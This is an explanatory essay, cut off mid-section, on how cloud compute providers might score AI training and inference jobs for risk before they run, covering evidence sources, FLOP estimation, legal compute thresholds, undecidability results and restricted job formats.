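# Risk scoring of AI compute jobs before they run: what code, data access and declared purpose can show

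## What a risk score for a compute job is and what is known before the run

Developers of AI models often rent the computers they use. A compute provider owns or operates data centres full of AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations, and customers pay to run programs on them. The best-known accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). A compute job is a program submitted to a provider, together with its settings and data. Training a language model, rendering a film and simulating the motion of stars are all compute jobs.

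A pre-run risk score is a number that someone assigns to a job before it starts, to rank or estimate its chance of contributing to harm. Scoring can help a provider recognise a harmful job before supplying any of the computing, rather than halfway through, when it has already supplied half. Scoring at this stage is difficult because the job hasn't done anything yet and most of the evidence comes from the customer.

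*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Providers would keep records, verify what customers do and in some cases withhold service. The paper's case study is US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and which the US government rescinded in January 2025. The paper's proposals concern the few customers who train the largest models. Scoring every job is more ambitious, because most jobs are small and their size reveals little about their purpose.

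In a fictional example, a customer wants to fine-tune an open model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, an open model is one that anyone can download, and parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The customer has 50,000 examples, asks for eight chips, and gives the purpose as "for customer support". The provider has to decide whether to run the job.

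### What exists before the job starts

At the moment of submission the provider, the customer or both may hold seven kinds of evidence about the job:

- The hardware request gives the type and number of chips, and often the length of time. In the example it is eight chips.
- The code and its settings determine what the machines will do. The settings of a training job, which practitioners call hyperparameters, include such things as how many times the program goes through the data.
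- The dependency list names the software packages, with versions, that the program needs.
- The data locations are the addresses from which the job reads its examples and to which it writes the finished model. An address is a long way short of the contents: the provider may know which storage folder holds the 50,000 examples without having read one of them.
- The requested permissions fix which storage, networks and other services the job may reach while it runs.
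- The customer's identity covers the account name, payment details and any history with the provider.
- The declaration is whatever the customer states about the job's type, size, data and purpose.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, collects several of these in a single form when a customer uses SageMaker, its managed service for training models. According to AWS's *CreateTrainingJob*, the documentation for that form, the customer specifies the training algorithm, the hyperparameters, the location of the input data, where to store the results, and the machines to use. The customer also specifies a role, which is a set of permissions the service uses to act on the customer's behalf. None of these fields covers what the model is for.

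Some kinds of evidence are much easier for a customer to falsify than others. Heim and colleagues judged that customers can fake much of the identity information but would find it very hard or impossible to alter billing records of the hardware they used. Those records are hard to falsify because a customer who asks for eight chips gets only eight and cannot train on more. The declared purpose is the easiest to falsify, since a customer with something to hide would enter the same "for customer support" as an honest one.

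### From a score to a decision

A risk score can be a ranking or a probability. A ranking score only puts jobs in order, so that a reviewer with time for twenty jobs looks at the top twenty. A job with 80 points need not be twice as risky as a job with 40. A probability score also estimates how likely each job is to contribute to harm. If a large group of jobs each score 0.02, about two in a hundred of them should turn out to contribute to harm, and checking this requires knowing how the jobs turned out.

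Either form needs thresholds before it can lead to an action. The natural actions, from mildest to harshest, are to approve the job, ask the customer a question, send the job to a human reviewer, or refuse it. Heim and colleagues describe versions of the last three. A provider could ask for a justification or evidence, as a bank does about a suspicious transfer. It could also slow or limit a job until the customer has the right approval, refer the case to a regulator, or withhold the chips altogether. If the customer-support job got a middling score, a sensible provider would ask whose customers these are and whether a reviewer may see a sample of the examples. The answer would give the provider more evidence about whether the job is harmless, which refusing the job would not.

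The right threshold depends on who is using the score. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that estimates, while a job runs, the probability that a chip is training a model. They point out that a regulator hunting for covert training would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a provider would probably set it high to avoid bothering legitimate customers. Both could use the same classifier without retraining it.

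Four measures describe how well a score does at a given threshold. Suppose that a provider scores 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are in fact harmful. The score flags 67 jobs: 18 harmful ones and 49 harmless ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Measure | What it means | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all jobs that are harmful | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Detection rate | Share of harmful jobs that the score flags | 18 of 20, or 90% |
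| False-positive rate | Share of harmless jobs that the score flags | 49 of 980, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged jobs that are harmful | 18 of 67, or 27% |

In the table, 2% of jobs are harmful, and the score detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of harmless jobs. Nearly three of every four customers the provider stops have done nothing wrong, because harmless jobs are so much more common. That proportion rises as harmful jobs become rarer. This problem can't be seen from accuracy, the share of all jobs that a score gets right. The score is about 95% accurate, while a provider that approved every job without looking would be 98% accurate.

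Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9%, a false-positive rate of 3.1% and a precision of 97.4%. Their classifier detected training, which is not a harm and was common in their data, making up 867 of the 1,404 recorded runs. Precision would be lower where the target is rarer, even if the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same. Heim and colleagues raised a related concern about earlier research in which classifiers distinguished AI jobs by model architecture with 95% accuracy. They wrote that a 5% error rate might still be too high for real use, given the possible consequences when a provider wrongly reports a customer to a regulator.

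### Four questions inside the word "risk"

The table depends on everyone agreeing which jobs are harmful. In practice, "risk" covers four questions that require different evidence.

One question is what the job will compute, meaning whether it trains a model, fine-tunes one, runs a finished one (inference) or does something unrelated to AI, and how much arithmetic it needs. Heim and colleagues split AI jobs into design, training, enhancement and deployment, and the customer-support job falls under enhancement. The hardware request and the code bear directly on this question, which is the one researchers have come closest to answering.

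The same script on the same eight chips could produce a help-desk assistant or a model that writes fraudulent messages in the voice of a bank's support team, depending on the 50,000 training examples. Even a finished model is hard to assess. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) explains that tests of a model's behaviour can only give a lower bound on its potential for harm, because the model may have abilities that the tests didn't reveal. Before the run there is no finished model to test, so an assessor has to predict what the model could do from the starting model and the data, which is what fine-tuning audits attempt.

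The customer's declared purpose, identity and history are evidence of what the customer intends, but the resulting model's capabilities may not match that intent. An honest company may produce a model with a dangerous ability it never wanted, and a fraudster may produce a model that does not work. Export officials have long faced the problem of judging what a buyer means to do with a product.

Whether harm follows depends on events outside the data centre: whether anyone deploys the model, who uses it, and what protects the people it affects. Reuel and colleagues call a model's performance in isolation an imperfect proxy for its effects in everyday use, and they found no structured, effective methods for measuring those effects. The fraud model might never be used, and the legitimate help-desk assistant might give thousands of people wrong advice about their refunds.

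It is easy to mistake evidence on one question for an answer to another. A classifier that recognises fine-tuning with 99% accuracy can identify what a job computes, but it does not reduce uncertainty about capability, intent or harm. For deliberate misuse, the probabilities of these three also multiply. Suppose, with invented figures again, that one customer in 100 intends harm, that half of those customers obtain a model capable of it, and that one in five of these then succeeds. The chance that a randomly chosen job leads to deliberate harm is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one in 1,000. Even a provider that fully understood the program might learn almost nothing from it about those three probabilities.

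### What providers can see

A provider can make little use of evidence it cannot inspect. Heim and colleagues sorted the information providers might collect into five categories, drawing on public information, privacy policies and conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers already collected customer information (names, billing addresses, internet addresses), billing-related technical information (the hardware requested and hours of use) and cluster-wide measurements, such as power consumption and network traffic between machines. Some also collected measurements from individual machines, such as how busy each chip was. Providers did not normally collect the fifth category, which was code, data and hyperparameters, and by design they typically could not inspect or keep it.

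Before a job runs, there is also no power draw, network traffic or chip activity to measure. A provider in the position that Heim and colleagues describe therefore has only the customer's identity, the hardware request and whatever else it chooses to ask for. That is enough for a coarse filter. A customer who requests tens of thousands of connected accelerators probably means to train a large model, and Heim and colleagues recommend starting with requests of that kind and ignoring the vast majority of jobs. A request for eight chips would fall well below the threshold of such a filter.

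Two large providers' published terms suggest that this 2024 position still broadly holds, with one real exception. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs*, as they stood in June 2026, count software, data and computational results as "customer content", which AWS promises not to access or use without the customer's agreement. A dependency list normally travels with the software, so the promise seems to cover it too. The definition excludes permissions, access controls, metadata tags and resource identifiers. On a separate page about personal data that customers upload, AWS makes exceptions for preventing fraud and abuse and for complying with the law, which could give it grounds to look in particular cases. But AWS generally bars its staff from accessing such data remotely, even for maintenance, and says it has designed its systems to prevent this.

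CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, is less clear about what customer data it may read. CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* (2026), like its *Privacy Policy* (2022), treats the data that the company processes for its customers separately. Under the newer policy, CoreWeave collects account details, usage metrics and logs. It also collects "inputs and outputs from service tools and offerings", for purposes that include debugging and analysing how customers use its services. The boundary between those inputs and protected customer data is not obvious from the wording, so a customer would have to ask whether CoreWeave may read a training script.

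Managed services are the exception. A provider that rents out bare machines need not receive the customer's training settings. When a customer uses SageMaker, however, AWS receives the hyperparameters in the request, before the job starts, although Heim and colleagues list hyperparameters among the things that providers do not collect. AWS has also checked these settings automatically for one narrow purpose. In an older version of its documentation, it warned that SageMaker would reject a training request if it detected security credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, in the settings. The check protects the customer and has nothing to do with misuse, but it shows that a provider can inspect a job's settings before the run and refuse the job. It does not show whether customers have agreed to let AWS read the same fields for signs of danger.

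For the fictional job on rented machines, the provider would know who is paying and that the request is for eight chips. It might also know which storage folder the job will read and, if it had asked, have a three-word statement of purpose. It would not have read the script or any of the 50,000 examples. A provider could make inspection a condition of service, or a government could require it, but Heim and colleagues consider routine access to customers' code and data unacceptable. They look instead to confidential computing, in which protected areas of a chip let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest, though they caution that nobody had fully validated the methods in production. A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed open research questions about such hardware.

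### An unsolved problem, and no known general score

Reuel and colleagues list classifying compute jobs, by which they mean only determining what a job computes, among the open problems of their field. They divide the problem into two parts. One is to classify jobs reliably from the high-level data that providers already hold, without invading customers' privacy and while hardware, software and algorithms keep changing. The other is to do so when customers try to defeat the classifier, for instance by adding noise to their chip usage or by splitting one job across several accounts or providers.

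Researchers have made quick progress since, though on jobs that are already running. Rahman and Tajdari distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, using readings that the chips already report, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from the power draw of a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, looked for departures from the work that an operator had declared. On one chip running a small model, his monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within about three seconds. These are strong results for checking a job against its declaration, but a provider cannot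 use these methods to compute a score before the run, and they do not separate harmful training from harmless training.

No provider is publicly known to score general compute jobs for risk from their code. This is based on published documents, not a thorough survey of the industry, and a provider with such a system would have good reason not to disclose it. Google, for example, acknowledges that it has an abuse detection system for Colab, a service that lets people run code on Google's machines through a web page, partly free of charge. It declines to give details because, it says, bad actors try to exploit the free computing. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the service forbid, among other things, cryptocurrency mining, password cracking and the creation of deepfakes (faked images or video of real people).

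What little users have seen of Google's system suggests that it is simpler than a risk score. Google added deepfakes to its list of forbidden uses in 2022. TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes* reports that a developer who then tried to train a deepfake model was warned that he might be "executing code that is disallowed". The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* reports that the program DeepFaceLab triggered the warning, but that FaceSwap, a program for the same purpose, did not at that time. A system that judged what code does would presumably have treated the two alike, so the difference better fits a check against a list of known programs. Such a list would not help with a customer's own fine-tuning script, which could be identical whether the training examples came from a help desk or a fraud ring.

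## Estimating a job's size and type from its code

The script for the customer-support job usually contains enough to estimate how much computation the job needs, though it does not show how anyone will use the finished model. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a language model, the number of parameters and the amount of text it processes are enough for a good estimate.

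Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model divides text into) that the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the program works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four.

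### From the script to a number

A fine-tuning script normally names the model it starts from, and that model's configuration file lists its dimensions. Suppose the file for the 8-billion-parameter model describes a transformer, the usual design for language models, with 32 layers that represent each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The parameters are stored in grids called matrices, so multiplying each matrix's height by its width and adding the results gives the parameter count.

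| Part of the model | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, per layer | Two of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024 | 42 million |
| Feed-forward, per layer | Three of 4,096 × 14,336 | 176 million |
| All 32 layers | 32 × 218 million | 6.98 billion |
| Vocabulary | Two of 128,256 × 4,096 | 1.05 billion |
| Total (N) | | 8.03 billion |

To find D, the assessor multiplies the number of tokens in the dataset by the number of passes the program makes through it. If the customer's 50,000 examples average 500 tokens and the script makes three passes, D is 75 million. The provider might get close to this figure from the file size, without reading any of the examples. A token is roughly four characters of English, so a plain text file of about 100 megabytes holds about 25 million tokens.

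The job therefore needs about 6 × 8 billion × 75 million, or 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. For comparison, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is about 2.8 million times the compute of the customer-support job. The larger job uses 63% of the threshold amount and would exceed it if the customer increased the training text from 15 trillion tokens to 24 trillion, which may mean changing one number in a settings file.

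Some jobs need a corrected formula. Many fine-tuning jobs freeze the original parameters and train only a small set of new ones. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for a frozen parameter instead of six, which would lower the estimate for the customer-support job to about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should include only those. For a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time, counting all of them would overstate the computation fifteenfold. Ignoring padding can lead to an underestimate, because a script that pads every 500-token example with blanks to 2,048 tokens makes the chips do about four times the work.

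Very long texts also add work that the formula leaves out, because attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. The error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

### Checking the number against the hardware request

A provider can make a second estimate without seeing the script, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in use and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the job achieves. For example, an H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, can perform 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. A request for 1,024 H100s for 30 days, at 40% utilisation, amounts to about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

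Utilisation is the uncertain part of the estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. In that range, the 1,024 chips would perform 0.5 to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, which caps this request at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An 8-bit format would roughly double that cap, but it would still be too low for the 70-billion-parameter job, which would take 1,024 chips six months at 40% utilisation.

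Heim and colleagues explain that the hardware figure is an upper bound on any one job's computation, because a customer can divide the rented time among several jobs or leave the chips idle. The figure is most informative when it differs from the estimate based on the script. On eight H100s at 40% utilisation, the customer-support job would take about 19 minutes. A customer who asked for the eight chips for a week would be renting more than 500 times the computation that the script seems to need. The customer may have an innocent reason, such as trying out many settings or keeping the finished assistant online, and the provider could ask. Even if the customer were lying, eight chips at that rate would need about a century to reach 10^25 FLOP.

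Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two methods' estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. That is accurate enough for the customer-support job but not for the 70-billion-parameter one, where doubling the estimate would push it over the EU threshold. The European Commission lets developers use either method but expects the result to be accurate to within 30%. For regulation, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method, because it works for any training technique and does not require developers to disclose their model's design. Before a run, though, the hardware method depends on a guess about utilisation, whereas a reviewer can read N and D directly from the script, and those values will hold if the job goes to plan.

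### Counting operations with a dry run

The 6ND formula suits standard language models. For other programs, software can count the operations one by one. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes about 2 × m × k × n operations. Passing a 500-token example through one of the feed-forward matrices in the table therefore takes 2 × 500 × 4,096 × 14,336, or about 59 billion, operations. This is two operations per parameter per token, the same figure as in the formula. FLOP profilers add up these counts across a whole model. They can largely ignore everything except matrix multiplication, which Erben and colleagues describe as nearly all of the work in current large models.

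A counter can get the dimensions from static analysis, which reads the program without running it, or from a dry run, which runs the program with placeholder data while a tool records each operation and how much memory it needs. PyTorch, a software framework that developers use for much of the world's training code, allows placeholders that have a height and a width but contain no numbers, so the tool can record a multiplication without the program computing it.

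A dry run can catch effects on memory use that static analysis of a model's structure tends to miss. In *xMem*, Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib (2025) give an example in which the same data needs a peak of either 118 or 196 megabytes, depending only on when the program releases one block. Moving the line of a training script that clears old results before the next step can also change the total. Their tool runs the first three training steps on an ordinary processor and replays the recorded memory requests through a simulation of the GPU's memory manager, so it does not need a GPU. Across 5,209 runs of 25 models, it cut the median relative error by 91% compared with earlier tools, which would reduce an error of 20% to about 2%. *Accurate GPU Memory Prediction for Deep Learning Jobs through Dynamic Analysis* (2025) reports an 84% reduction with a similar method, tested only on image-recognition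 networks.

Providers have a commercial reason to want these predictions, since jobs that run out of memory crash. Shi and colleagues cite figures from Microsoft and Meta that attribute 9% of failed training jobs to running out of memory. A provider that introduced dry runs to prevent these crashes could also use the resulting records for risk scoring, if its customers agreed.

Researchers have also become good at predicting how long a training step will take. *Maya* (2025) describes a system that emulates the GPU so training code can run as if the hardware were there. Its predictions were within 1% of the actual time for about 65% of the arrangements tested on eight older V100 chips, and within 10% for 90% of arrangements on 64 H100s. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) covers jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs and reports an average error of 0.58% and a maximum of 1.98%, though its method needs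 some real GPUs to run parts of the job. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) describes a way to imitate a 64-GPU job using one GPU, with errors between 1.39% and 4.14% when the time chips spend communicating had to be estimated.

These percentages are hard to compare because developers test their predictors on different chips, software and models, and sometimes measure different things, as Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LM-SimBench*. They ran the same test on two predictors. vTrain, which uses measurements from real hardware, had an error of 1.86%, while Calculon, which uses only equations, had an error of nearly 9%. The comparison covered only six of the ten arrangements in the test set, because at least one of the two predictors gave no valid answer for the other four.

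For risk scoring, all of these errors are tiny compared with the factor of 2.8 million that separates the customer-support job from the EU threshold. But the researchers tested only ordinary neural-network training with known settings, and nobody was trying to mislead the predictor. The results are therefore weak evidence about film rendering or astronomy jobs, and no evidence about a customer who writes code to make a job look smaller than it is. The predictors also estimate the time for only one step, so one that is right to within 1% still gives the wrong total if the number of steps is wrong.

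### Telling training from inference

A training program measures the error in a model's predictions and computes gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. It then passes the gradients to an optimiser, the routine that updates the parameters. Inference, which means running a finished model, needs none of these steps. In PyTorch, `loss.backward()` computes the gradients and `optimizer.step()` updates the parameters. A typical inference script has neither call and often includes an instruction that turns off gradient tracking.

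Static analysis can look for these calls and check whether the program can reach them, which matters because many software packages contain training routines that a given job never uses. A dry run is more direct because it records what the program does in its first few steps. Shi and colleagues collect a trace of this kind to predict memory use. It also links each forward operation to its gradient calculation and marks when the program clears its gradients, so an assessor could use the same trace to see whether a job trains a model.

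Memory use can also help distinguish training from inference. Holding the 8-billion-parameter model for inference takes about 16 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Training all of its parameters commonly takes around 16 bytes each, or 128 gigabytes, because the program must also keep the gradients and the optimiser's records. Only the inference job would fit on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training only a small set of new parameters would take far less memory than full training, so low memory use doesn't rule out training.

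The update to the model's parameters is the most reliable of these signs. Programs can compute gradients for other reasons, such as finding which words in a question most influenced an answer, and some use an optimiser to adjust an image without changing the model.

Inference can also be one stage of training. A customer might have a large model write a million answers in one job and train a second model on them in the next. Anyone reading the first script would correctly label it inference but could easily miss that it was producing training data. If that data is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate it towards the second model's training, including computation for answers the developer discards.

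No published study appears to have measured how often assessors can make the distinction correctly from code alone. Results from classifiers that monitor running chips do not apply to scripts, though each method might improve the other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that even temporary access to code would make it easier to classify jobs by power consumption, because it would supply correctly labelled examples.

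### Where the estimate breaks down

The most common obstacle is probably that programmers often leave the important numbers out of a script and supply them when they start the job, so that they can reuse the script. The same file might fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters in one run and one with 70 billion in the next. A provider that wants an estimate has to collect the settings along with the code and make sure the customer can't change them afterwards.

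Some programs don't fix the amount of work in advance, even when every setting is known. A script may keep training a model until it stops improving on a set of test questions, which could take two passes through the data or twenty. A dry run of three steps doesn't help, because those steps look the same whether the job stops after a hundred steps or a million. Often the programmer also sets a maximum, which the assessor can use for a worst-case estimate.

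A program can also download more code once it has started, and scripts routinely fetch packages, models and updates this way. Static analysis can examine only the instruction to download, and a dry run without internet access may fail at that line. If the downloaded code contains the training loop, the provider's size estimate leaves out the training.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, causes a different kind of error. 6ND counts only the learning, but much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. In an example from Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it. A formula that counted only the training would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

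The same effect can occur on a smaller scale with language models. Suppose a program has a model write 100 answers to a question and then trains it on the best ten. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. If the answers are equally long, the job takes 260 operations per parameter for each token of that length (200 for writing and 60 for training), while 6ND gives 60. The length of the answers may also change as the model learns, which nobody can tell from the script.

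The hardware bound holds despite all of these problems because it does not depend on what the program does, including any code that arrives later. If a provider limits a job to eight chips for one day, the job cannot exceed about 6.8 × 10^20 FLOP in the 16-bit format. However, the bound applies to only one rental, so a customer can exceed it in total by spreading the work across several accounts. It is also loose, since it allows nearly 200 times the computation in the customer-support script.

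### What legal thresholds stand for

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for a model's risk because it is one of the few facts anyone can estimate before the model exists. The following thresholds are in force, except those in the US executive order.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose |
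| One third of the original model's training compute | EU guidelines | A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties for the result |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk; the developer must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents |
| 10^26 | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | The model counts as a frontier model, with safety and transparency duties for its developer |
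| 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | The developer had to report to the government |

The EU kept its thresholds when it amended its AI law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment delayed many rules for high-risk uses of AI but not the duties for general-purpose models.

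The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as a proxy for breadth of ability because models with about a billion parameters typically need that much computation when trained on large amounts of data. Its examples show why it did not simply count parameters. A model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because it used 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and far less training text took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

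The EU uses the higher figure as a sign that a model is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues argue that such a threshold works best for finding the 10 or 20 most advanced models, so that regulators can examine them closely. It also tends to spare small developers, because computation on that scale is expensive. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute has become a weaker indicator of ability, as developers find more efficient methods and get more out of models after the main training run. The Commission also calls training compute an imperfect proxy.

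For the 10^25 threshold, the EU counts a model's cumulative computation, which can include earlier training and private data generation in separate jobs. It excludes failed experiments and calculations that a program repeats to save memory. A provider that sees only one script can estimate only that job's contribution to the total.

The rule for modified models comes closest to covering the customer-support job. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that when a company cannot know or estimate the original training compute of a systemic-risk model, it should use one third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold instead. If the 8-billion-parameter model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. The customer's fine-tuning is about 67,000 times too small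 for the rule to apply.

The revoked US order took account of the type of training data as well as the size of the job. It set the reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, than for other models. To apply such a rule, a provider has to know what the data is. A script that trains on DNA can have the same N and D as one that trains on customer emails, so their size estimates would be identical.

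For ordinary training scripts, an estimate of size and type is a good guide to what a job will compute. It can also reliably identify the few jobs large enough to produce a frontier model. It can't show what a model will be able to do, even for very large jobs. For example, the European Commission treats a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on broad text as probably general-purpose, but one trained with the same amount to play chess as out of scope.

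Small jobs can matter too. Erben and colleagues examined one late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, an openly documented language model, in which the model learns to prefer better answers. That stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. It raised the model's average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that low-compute techniques of this kind can greatly strengthen particular abilities that matter for systemic risk. The customer-support job is more than a hundred times smaller than that stage, but a provider can't treat it as harmless on size alone.

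## What code leaves undetermined

A provider can estimate the job's size and type from the customer-support script and its settings, but it can learn much less about what the finished model is for. One reason applies to all software, since no method can correctly predict what every program will do from its text alone. Another is specific to machine learning, where a model's behaviour comes largely from training data that the script only points to. A provider can avoid the first problem by accepting only simple programs that it can check, but it would still learn nothing about the data.

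### Rice's theorem

A simple text search can show whether a script contains the line `optimizer.step()`, but whether the script ever trains a model depends on its behaviour. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can answer a question about behaviour correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result on the halting problem, which showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a program called HALTS could always decide this correctly. A programmer could then write another program that runs HALTS on its own text and does the opposite of what HALTS predicts, looping forever if HALTS predicts it will finish and stopping if HALTS predicts it will run forever. HALTS would be wrong about this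 program either way, so HALTS cannot exist.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, extends this argument to programs that spread viruses, and the same steps work for a compute provider's questions. Suppose that a checker could read any job and decide whether it ever saves a trained model to the customer's storage. Take any program P, and build a job that does two things in order:

1. It runs P, sending anything that P tries to save to a temporary folder, which it later deletes.
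2. It trains a tiny model and saves it to the customer's storage.

This job saves a trained model only if P finishes, because otherwise it never gets to step 2. The checker could therefore tell whether P finishes by reading the job. Turing proved that no program can do this for every P, so the checker cannot exist. (The job uses a temporary folder because P might save a model of its own and then run forever.) The same proof works for any other behaviour put in step 2.

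### Cohen's result on viruses

Fred Cohen, a pioneer of computer virus research, reached a similar conclusion more directly. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) treats a virus as a program that infects other programs, and supposes that a detector can always recognise one from its code. He then describes a program that runs the detector on itself. The program does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus and infects other files if the detector clears it, so the detector is wrong in both cases.

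Cohen used the same argument to prove that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a program do the same thing. This matters to a provider that keeps a list of forbidden programs, because a customer can rewrite a forbidden program in endlessly many ways without changing what it does.

Cohen also noticed that detecting the behaviour would not show whether it was harmful. A compiler is a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. By Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, because it modifies another program to include an evolved copy of itself. Programmers do this routinely and for good reasons. Someone still has to define legitimate use, which Cohen's proof does not do.

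### What the proofs leave open

Rice's and Cohen's results rule out a procedure that always finishes and is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs customers submit. As Evans points out, a detector can also avoid one kind of error completely if it accepts enough of the other. It can miss no viruses by flagging every program, or raise no false alarms by flagging none, but useful detectors fall between these extremes.

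Cohen suggested much the same compromise in 1984. He proposed looking for events that are rare in normal use and reporting them above some threshold, which is close to a risk score. This would catch many viruses but make some errors. He also saw that an attacker who knows a fixed threshold can stay below it. A detector can identify any particular virus, for example by its first line, but an attacker can defeat that detector by changing the line.

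The proofs assume unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A provider that stops every job after 24 hours can in principle find out what any job does in that time by running it. But by then it has already supplied the computing, and no method is guaranteed to be much quicker for programs in general.

A short dry run can't resolve what the code leaves undetermined, because a program may change its behaviour on a certain date or after a certain number of steps. In their review of undecidable problems in malware analysis, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include the detection of such triggers. A provider can sometimes prevent a behaviour without predicting it. For example, if it worries that a job will send data to an outside address, it can block the connection.

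### Restricted job formats

The theorems apply to programs that can do anything a computer can do, so a provider can also avoid them by accepting only more limited programs. In the abstract of his work on viruses, Cohen (1984) named systems without this general ability among the few that had any potential for protection. He thought such systems were of little practical interest at the time because people wanted computers that could run any program. Restrictions are more practical for a compute provider because many of its customers want to do the same few things.

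In the strictest version, the customer submits no code. They choose a starting model, a data folder, the number of passes through the data and a few other settings, and the provider runs its own training program. The provider therefore already knows what the program does, and can make a good estimate of the job's size from the settings. The customer-support job would fit this format easily.

A looser version accepts the customer's own code if every loop has a maximum number of repetitions, every matrix has stated dimensions, and the program calls only approved functions and doesn't download more code. A checker can then confirm that the job will finish and calculate an upper limit on its operations. These rules address several causes of unreliable size estimates, including scripts that train until the model stops improving and scripts that fetch their training loop from the internet. But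 the upper limit may be much higher than the number of operations the job needs.

Many programming languages already work this way on a small scale. Before a program runs, the compiler checks that it never does things like add a number to a piece of text, and rejects any program for which it can't confirm this. Some of the rejected programs would have run without error. A checker for a restricted job format would also reject some harmless jobs, but if it is sound, no job that passes can break the rules. A customer whose program is too complicated for the checker could instead supply a mathematical proof that the program obeys the rules, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

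Customers who invent new training methods or run simulations would find it hard to work within such a format. A provider could handle their jobs separately, with human review or a limit on the number of chips. It could also factor the use of unrestricted code into the score, although this would penalise researchers whose work requires it.

The larger problem is that even the strictest format has a field for the data's location. A fraudster could fill in the form correctly, and the provider would know exactly how the model would be trained but not what it would learn.

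### Behaviour that comes from data and weights

A training program can be written as a function:

final weights = T(starting weights, data, settings)

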